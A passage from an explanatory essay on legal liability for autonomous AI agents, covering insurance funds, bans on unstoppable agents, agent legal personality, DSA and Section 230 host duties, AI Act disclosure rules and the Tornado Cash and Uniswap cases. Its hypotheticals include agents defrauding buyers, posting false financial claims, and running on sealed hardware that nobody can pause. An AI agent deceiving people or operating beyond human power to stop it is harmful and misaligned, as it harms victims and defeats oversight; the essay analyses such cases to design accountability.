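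Insurers normally refuse to cover a customer's deliberate fraud, which would leave Marta with nothing. Many countries address a similar problem in car insurance by requiring the insurer to pay the victim first and then pursue the driver. Insurers would also struggle to set prices, because there is little history of claims and a single flaw in a popular model could make thousands of agents fail at once. They would probably have to start with low limits, but even $50,000 of cover would be worth far more to a victim than an unlimited claim against someone who can't pay.

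The worst operators won't buy insurance at all. A fund could compensate their victims, as funds already do for victims of uninsured drivers. If operators paid a $50 annual levy on each of 10,000 insured agents, the fund would collect $500,000, enough to repay 41 buyers like Marta. Honest operators might reasonably resent paying for criminals, and the fund would attract fraudulent claims. The EU's product liability directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases in which nobody is liable or the liable company is bankrupt. This provision covers only damage from defective products.

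### Banning agents that nobody can stop

Lawmakers could try to prevent harm by banning the launch of agents that nobody can stop. They could require every agent that controls more than, say, $10,000 to have at least one identified person or group with the power to pause it. Abandoning an agent without handing over that power would be an offence, much as abandoning an animal is in many countries.

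An anonymous operator could ignore the ban as easily as any other rule. But launching a sealed agent usually takes more than one person, and the company that rents out the processor could check the agent's code through remote attestation before running it. The company would refuse to run code that had no working pause function. Operators could still avoid this check by building their own hardware or using sellers in other countries.

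The ban would also apply to people with good reasons to want an unstoppable system, such as those who send money to dissidents. Exempting simple smart contracts, which are far more predictable than language models, would address much of this concern.

Hu and Rong would rely less on telling people what to do and more on limits built into the networks, such as compulsory checks and caps on an agent's resources. They compare these limits to a motorway's central barrier, which works whatever the driver intends. The comparison leaves out the highway authority that builds the barrier. On an open blockchain, somebody has to persuade developers and validators to adopt the limits, and an agent's operator may be able to move to a network without them. Hu and Rong recognise that people would need a legitimate say in these limits and a way to contest them, which is difficult when a network has no agreed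 government.

### Giving an agent its own legal personality

A company is a legal person although it has no body or mind, so an agent could in principle become one too. It could then own money, sign contracts and be sued. Hu and Rong discuss a proposal for an "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that humans own and AI systems run. They accept that this would give victims somebody to sue but object that punishing the owners wouldn't stop an agent that runs on sealed hardware. The owners might also be blamed for something they couldn't control.

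The first objection matters less to someone like Marta, who mainly wants her $12,000 back. But legal personality could still leave her worse off, because companies usually have limited liability. At the moment she can pursue the two funds for the full amount. If the agent were a company, she could normally claim only what the company owned, and the funds could keep their past profits.

Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring minimum capital, insurance and a human director with the power to shut the agent down. An honest business would get limited liability in return for being easy to find, which would be a reasonable bargain, but it wouldn't attract a fraudster. Copying also makes enforcement harder, because an operator could put one copy of an agent into a well-funded company while other copies did the risky work outside it.

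Automatically granting legal personality to any agent that has lost its owner would be a mistake, because the agent would gain rights over its money before anyone had made sure that it could pay its debts or comply with court orders.

### Paying victims from the agent's wallet

Courts can sometimes act against property without knowing who owns it. For example, a creditor can have a ship arrested in port and sold even if the owner never appears. Marta could ask a court to treat the agent's wallet similarly and order the stablecoin's issuer to freeze the balance. An unknown owner can sometimes be notified through the wallet itself. In 2022 a New York court let the exchange LCX serve legal papers by sending a token to a wallet that held money stolen from the exchange.

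To pay the victims, the court would also need the issuer to cancel the frozen tokens and create replacements, or somebody would need the wallet's key. If the agent held ether, the court could do little until it reached an exchange. The agent could also spend everything before Marta found a lawyer.

Suppose she is quick enough and the wallet still holds $30,000. The 40 buyers lost $480,000 between them, and dividing the $30,000 equally would give each $750. If the court paid claims in the order they arrived, the first two buyers would get all their money back, the third would get half, and the other 37 would get nothing. A court-appointed receiver could collect the claims and divide the money fairly, but the receiver's fees would come out of the same $30,000.

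## Must servers, developers and validators answer for agents that use their networks?

People who run servers or write software for these networks rarely have to pay for what a stranger's agent does, unless they knew about the harm and could have stopped it. Under EU law, server operators should act once someone reports illegal content, while US law often protects them even after a report. The law on blockchains is less settled, and the main US cases didn't involve AI agents.

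### A volunteer whose server hosts the agent

Suppose Lena runs a Mastodon server in Leipzig for 200 people, and Ines's agent has an account there. The agent falsely claims that an exchange is bankrupt. The exchange can't find Ines, so it writes to Lena.

The main EU law here is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. Article 6 protects a hosting service from liability for what its users store, as long as it doesn't know the material is illegal. Once it knows, it must promptly remove or block the material. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor users, so Lena didn't have to read the agent's posts before the exchange complained.

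The exchange's message could end that protection. Under Article 16, Lena must give people an easy way to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the post is illegal. "Your bot is lying about us" probably isn't enough, but a link to the post and a letter from the exchange's auditor might be. If Lena then leaves the post up, the exchange could sue her under national law. If she deletes it promptly, she keeps her protection from damages, although a court could still order her to hand over Ines's email address.

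The DSA may not cover Lena, because it applies to services normally provided for payment, which can include showing advertisements or collecting data. *Haftung von Serverbetreibern und Bestimmung der Nutzerzahlen dezentraler Netzwerke* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that lawyers disagree about which services to compare a server like hers with. Her server falls outside the DSA if it is compared only with other volunteer servers, but inside if it is also compared with X, Threads and Bluesky. The wider comparison seems more natural, since few users care which software runs in the background.

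Lena might not want to win that argument, because she would lose the DSA's protection along with its duties. The difference would be small in Germany, where a court can already order a host to take down a user's defamatory post, but the host has to check a post only after someone points out the problem. The parliament's research service adds that whoever runs the server is responsible, not whoever wrote its software. The exchange would therefore have a hard time suing Mastodon's programmers.

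If the DSA does apply, Lena has only some of a large platform's duties. The lighter rules cover businesses with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in yearly turnover or assets, and the research service thinks small fediverse servers can qualify.

| Duty under the DSA | Does a small server have it? |
|---|---|
| Give authorities and users a contact point | Yes |
| Publish its rules, including any on agents | Yes |
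| Accept reports of illegal content | Yes |
| Explain a removal to the account holder | Yes, except for deceptive bulk advertising |
| Tell the police about suspected threats to life | Yes |
| Publish a yearly transparency report | No |
| Run an internal appeals system | No |
| Suspend people who often post illegal content | No |

A server's size is a poor guide to how much harm an agent on it can do. The research service reports that Gürtler (2025), in *Unpacking the Fediverse*, a briefing for a Brussels think tank, objects that risk depends more on a server's total reach. Ines's agent could reach far more people than Lena's 200 members. Still, making Lena publish a yearly report wouldn't reduce that reach, and she already has to act on the exchange's complaint, which is the duty that matters most to the exchange.

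### A volunteer whose server only receives the posts

Jonas runs another Mastodon server. Two of his members follow the agent, so his server has stored a copy of the false claim. He has never dealt with Ines.

The DSA's drafters didn't have this situation clearly in mind. If Jonas's server counts as a host for the copy, the exchange can report the post to him directly and he must act on a good report. If it counts as a cache, meaning a temporary store that speeds up delivery, Article 5 would require him to delete the copy only after he learned that the original was gone or that a court or authority had ordered its removal. Hosting seems the better description, because a Mastodon server keeps copies, often for months, so that its members can read and reply to them.

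In either case Jonas isn't liable before he knows about the post, and he can delete only his own copy. The exchange may have to send the same letter to hundreds of servers, which is a good reason to start with Lena.

### Section 230 in the United States

American law gives both volunteers stronger protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Since a 1997 ruling in favour of AOL, courts have applied Section 230 even to services that ignored a complaint. If Lena and Jonas ran their servers from Ohio, the exchange's defamation claim against either of them would almost certainly fail.

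Section 230 also protects people who remove material in good faith, so Ines would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against Lena for suspending the agent. The law applies to services of any size. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that it could protect a man who ran a small email newsletter about stolen art.

The protection has exceptions, including federal crimes and copyright. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required websites that carry users' posts to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Small servers are not exempt, so an agent that posted such images could create urgent work for a volunteer who runs one in the United States or Europe.

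Section 230 covers only information that "another" person or organisation provided. Ines's agent wrote its claim with a model that Lena has nothing to do with, so Section 230 protects Lena. A host that also ran the model would have less certain protection, because it would have helped to create the post. A service that only gives agents accounts, as kept.live offered to do, has a better defence than one that sells a complete agent.

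### Mastodon's terms and the German regulator

The organisation behind Mastodon runs two servers, mastodon.social and mastodon.online, and has the same legal duties for them as any other host. Its new terms of service took effect on 31 August 2026 and apply only to people registered on those servers. Mastodon had to start again after publishing a first version in 2025, partly because readers thought the terms covered the whole network. They also disliked a clause that forced disputes into private arbitration.

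The terms set out users' responsibilities and what they may do on the two servers. If an agent is registered there, the agreement would be with its operator. The agreement gives Mastodon firmer grounds for closing the agent's account, but it doesn't give an outsider such as the exchange a claim for compensation.

Mastodon also had several exchanges with the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator responsible for the DSA, in the first half of 2026. It says these influenced the terms and its approach to moderation, but doesn't say what the regulator wanted. It planned to add sections in December on how to report illegal content and how moderation and appeals work. Most of the more than 2,000 complaints that the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) received about all online services in 2025 concerned poor explanations for moderators' decisions or reporting systems that were hard to use.

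Officials can contact Mastodon through its *Point of Contact for Authorities*, but that covers only Mastodon's own products. An official with a concern about an agent on Lena's server has to write to her. Mastodon is considering offering other administrators legal advice and a tool that would generate terms for them, which would probably help Lena more than additional duties would.

### The KIDS Act and the missing central company

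The European Commission proposed a much stricter law on 17 September 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms. The European Parliament and the member states are still debating it. The proposal is mainly about child safety, but the dispute is relevant here because the law would put heavy duties on everyone who runs a social server.

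Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the DSA's rule on protecting children requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures and exempts small firms. The KIDS Act would cover small firms too. The Commission rightly argues that small services can also harm children, but it concedes that it can't estimate the cost to the small providers that the DSA exempts.

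In *The Platform, Singular*, Hof (2026) objects that the proposal assumes one company controls each network. Hof imagines a regulator writing to ask a service how it would hide a teenager's posts from strangers. Instagram can answer from its Dublin office, and because it runs the app and all the servers, its decision takes effect everywhere. On the fediverse, the regulator would need to write to tens of thousands of servers, many with unknown operators. A server's operator doesn't control the apps people use or the software's design, and can't hide copies of posts that have already gone to followers' servers.

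The same test applies to agents. If a law required servers to remove all undisclosed agents, Lena could close an agent's account on her own server if she spotted it. She couldn't remove the agent from Jonas's server, so the law would have to judge her by what she did rather than by whether the agent was gone.

The Social Web Foundation (2026), Mastodon and many other organisations warned lawmakers on 1 December that safer alternatives to the big platforms often can't afford to comply. IFTAS (2026) made a similar case a day earlier, using its 2026 survey of server operators. In that survey, 64.8% of the services were informal volunteer projects with no legal entity behind them, and a third kept their servers in Germany. IFTAS, which represents moderators, predicts that many would have to shut down or risk breaking the law, but nobody has counted how many would close.

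IFTAS asks for exemptions for small non-profits and volunteer services, and for a guarantee that people who write open-source server software won't be liable for how others use it. It would leave age controls to phones and app stores. But Hof points out that the joint statement also calls for dropping the app stores' age-rating duty. If lawmakers accepted both sets of objections, parents would have few intermediaries left to rely on.

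### The duty to disclose an AI

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the people behind an AI system instead of on the servers that carry its posts. Article 50 distinguishes a provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, from a deployer, who decides to use it and for what purpose. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains three duties that matter for agents:

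| Duty | Who has it | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-made text, images, audio and video | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has properly reviewed | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

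The later December date comes from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026) explains that the amendments gave Article 50 only this one extension. Many companies had mistaken the amendments for a general delay.

The first duty requires agents to disclose more than any bot flag does. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission's guidelines require an agent that may deal with people to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Ropes & Gray warn that a vague label such as "agent" is not enough. Mastodon's bot flag probably isn't enough either, since scripts carry it too.

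According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer needs to have decided how and why to use the system, but doesn't necessarily need technical control over it. Someone who launches an agent and then gives up all technical control over it could therefore still be its deployer.

Ines is a harder case because the Act leaves out people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the Commission treats an activity as professional if it regularly brings in money. If her agent makes a steady trading profit, she may be a deployer. As a deployer, she would have had to label the agent's claim about the exchange as AI-written, because it was financial news that no human had reviewed. The label might have made traders more sceptical, but it would not have corrected the claim. If she built the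 agent herself, she might also count as a provider and have the first two duties.

Lena and Jonas are neither. The European Commission excludes hosts that only pass on other people's AI content, but strongly encourages them to keep any marks on it.

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office can intervene only in limited cases, such as when one company provides both the model and the agent. An authority can act against a company that sells undisclosed agents, which would have been a good way to deal with a platform such as iLands, but it can't fine an operator it can't identify. Open-source agent software also has to meet the disclosure duties, but an anonymous operator can download it and delete the instruction to disclose. To identify that operator, the authority would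 need records from a host, a model company or a payment firm, and a Nostr relay may have no such records.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

Blockchain developers face a different question, because their programs can keep running after they have left. The best-known case concerns Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides the link between the sender and receiver of a payment. Many users each deposit the same amount, such as one ether, into a shared pool and keep a secret note. They can later withdraw that amount to a new address by proving they hold a valid note, without revealing which deposit was theirs. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the main contracts.

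In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash and the addresses of its contracts on its sanctions list. It said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Americans could no longer lawfully use the contracts, even for ordinary privacy.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury in a case funded by the exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled for them in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury. The sanctions law let the government block the property of foreign persons, and the judges reasoned that something is property only if a person can own it and keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone, including the North Koreans, from using the unchangeable contracts, so the judges held that the Treasury had no power to block them. They accepted that criminals would benefit and said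 that updating the law was Congress's job. In March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list.

This ruling protected the contracts but not the people who had made them. In 2023 prosecutors in New York charged two of the founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. They argued that Storm had helped run a business whose website most people used to access the contracts, and that he had kept profiting after he knew criminals were using it. Storm's lawyers answered that he couldn't have stopped anyone. Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla held that a person can be in the business of transmitting money without controlling it.

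In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a second trial on the two undecided charges. Meanwhile a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, had said that writing code without ill intent isn't a crime. He said the department wouldn't bring new charges like the one Storm was convicted on if the software was truly decentralised and its developers never held users' money. A later administration can change that policy.

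### Uniswap and other people's fraud

Failla also decided the main civil case. Uniswap is an exchange that runs on smart contracts, and anyone can use it to create a market for a new token. A group of investors bought tokens that turned out to be scams. They couldn't identify the fraudsters, so they sued the company that developed Uniswap, its founder and several of its investors.

In 2023 Judge Failla dismissed the case. The company had written the general trading contracts, which worked as intended and had plenty of lawful uses, while the fraudsters had created the scam tokens. She compared the claim to suing the maker of a self-driving car because somebody used one to rob a bank. In February 2025 an appeals court upheld her decision on the federal claims but sent the state-law claims back to her, and she dismissed those in March 2026.

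The victims had suffered a loss and had nobody to sue, much like Marta after the graphics-card fraud. The court thought this was unfortunate but didn't accept it as a reason to make the developers pay.

### What carries over to agents

A developer who publishes a general toolkit for building agents looks a lot like Uniswap's developers, because the toolkit's developer doesn't know about any particular fraud and gives everyone the same software. That defence weakens if the developer also hosts the agents, takes a share of their income and continues after receiving evidence of fraud. The developer is then running a service, and prosecutors would compare them with Storm.

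The Fifth Circuit's ruling is of limited help to an agent's code. Tornado Cash's contracts run on every computer that keeps Ethereum's ledger, so no owner can exclude anyone from using them. An agent's program usually runs on a machine that somebody owns, even when a sealed processor hides what the program is doing. The agent's tokens are also property. The ruling would be most relevant to an agent whose whole program was an unchangeable smart contract, but today's language models are far too large to run that way.

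A compute seller has better guidance in Europe than in the United States. The DSA's preamble lists cloud computing among its examples of hosting, so a seller can have the same protection from liability as Lena and the same duty to act on a good report. The seller can't look inside a sealed machine, but it doesn't need to if the report contains enough evidence. In the United States, Section 230 might protect a seller from a defamation claim. It is much less likely to protect against a claim that the seller knowingly kept a theft going, because that claim isn't about publishing.

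None of these rulings concerned a validator. One who includes an agent's payment in a block usually knows nothing about it except the addresses, the amount and the fee. Refusing it achieves little alone. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and if a share f of validators refuse a transaction, it waits on average

12 ÷ (1 − f)

seconds, assuming the others all accept it. In November 2022, after the sanctions, about 79% of new blocks came through services that left out Tornado Cash payments. By this formula such a payment would still have gone through in about a minute. Even if 99% refused, it would take only 20 minutes. A duty on individual validators would therefore cost all of them something and stop almost nothing.

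### Should people who carry an agent's acts have more duties?

Such duties are attractive because a victim can often find the server even when the operator is anonymous. Lena has a domain name and an email address, and she can close the account in a minute. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop expected that platforms facing liability would limit what agents can do and demand strict proof of identity. Someone who has just lost $12,000 to an agent may see those changes as progress.

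But many of the costs don't depend on a server's size. Suppose legal advice, a certified checking system and a yearly report cost €2,000 a year. That is €10 for each of Lena's members, and less than one cent for each of mastodon.social's roughly 269,000 active users. Lena would have good reason to close her server and send her members there. Even a company may withdraw, as Bluesky did in August 2025 when it at first blocked its app in Mississippi instead of complying with the state's new age-check law, saying that small teams couldn't afford what the law required.

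A network with a few large hosts would be easier to police, and some people would accept having fewer hosts for that reason. But it would harm communities like woof.group, whose members need moderators who know them. An operator who wants to avoid the rules can run a private server, so the duties would drive out volunteers before fraudsters.

Strict liability would also encourage server operators to delete too much. Suppose Lena would owe €5,000 for leaving up an illegal post, while keeping a lawful post is worth about €10 to her. She should then delete any reported post with more than about a 0.2% chance of being illegal. An agent can write a thousand plausible complaints in an afternoon, so people could easily use one to get a critic's lawful posts deleted.

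Duties that grow with a party's knowledge and control would avoid most of this. Lena would have to read complaints, act on any that are specific and well supported, and forward the rest to the agent's operator. Jonas would only have to delete his copy. A compute seller would have to pause a machine after a court order or strong evidence of continuing theft. Toolkit authors would have no duties for publishing code, but would have a host's duties if they also ran the agents. Individual validators would have no duty to screen payments. The DSA already treats hosts roughly this way, and under its preamble, requests should generally go to whoever can act against the particular item.

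The weakness of this approach is that people can avoid duties by avoiding knowledge or giving up control. A host could leave its mail unopened, so a proper report should count as knowledge once it reaches the published contact address, whether or not anyone reads it. Giving up control is harder to deal with, but lawmakers could follow the Commission's guidelines and look at who decided to launch the agent.

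It also wouldn't help much when an agent's operator runs the server. The victim would then have to go to the firm that supplies the machine or the domain name, and might need a court order in another country. That is slow, but most of those firms have staff and lawyers, so they can handle the work better than Lena can.

Volume should matter as well as size. These duties would add very little work for a server with 200 human members and three complaints a year. A server that offered accounts to 10,000 agents would need somebody to answer complaints every day, even if it had no employees when it opened.
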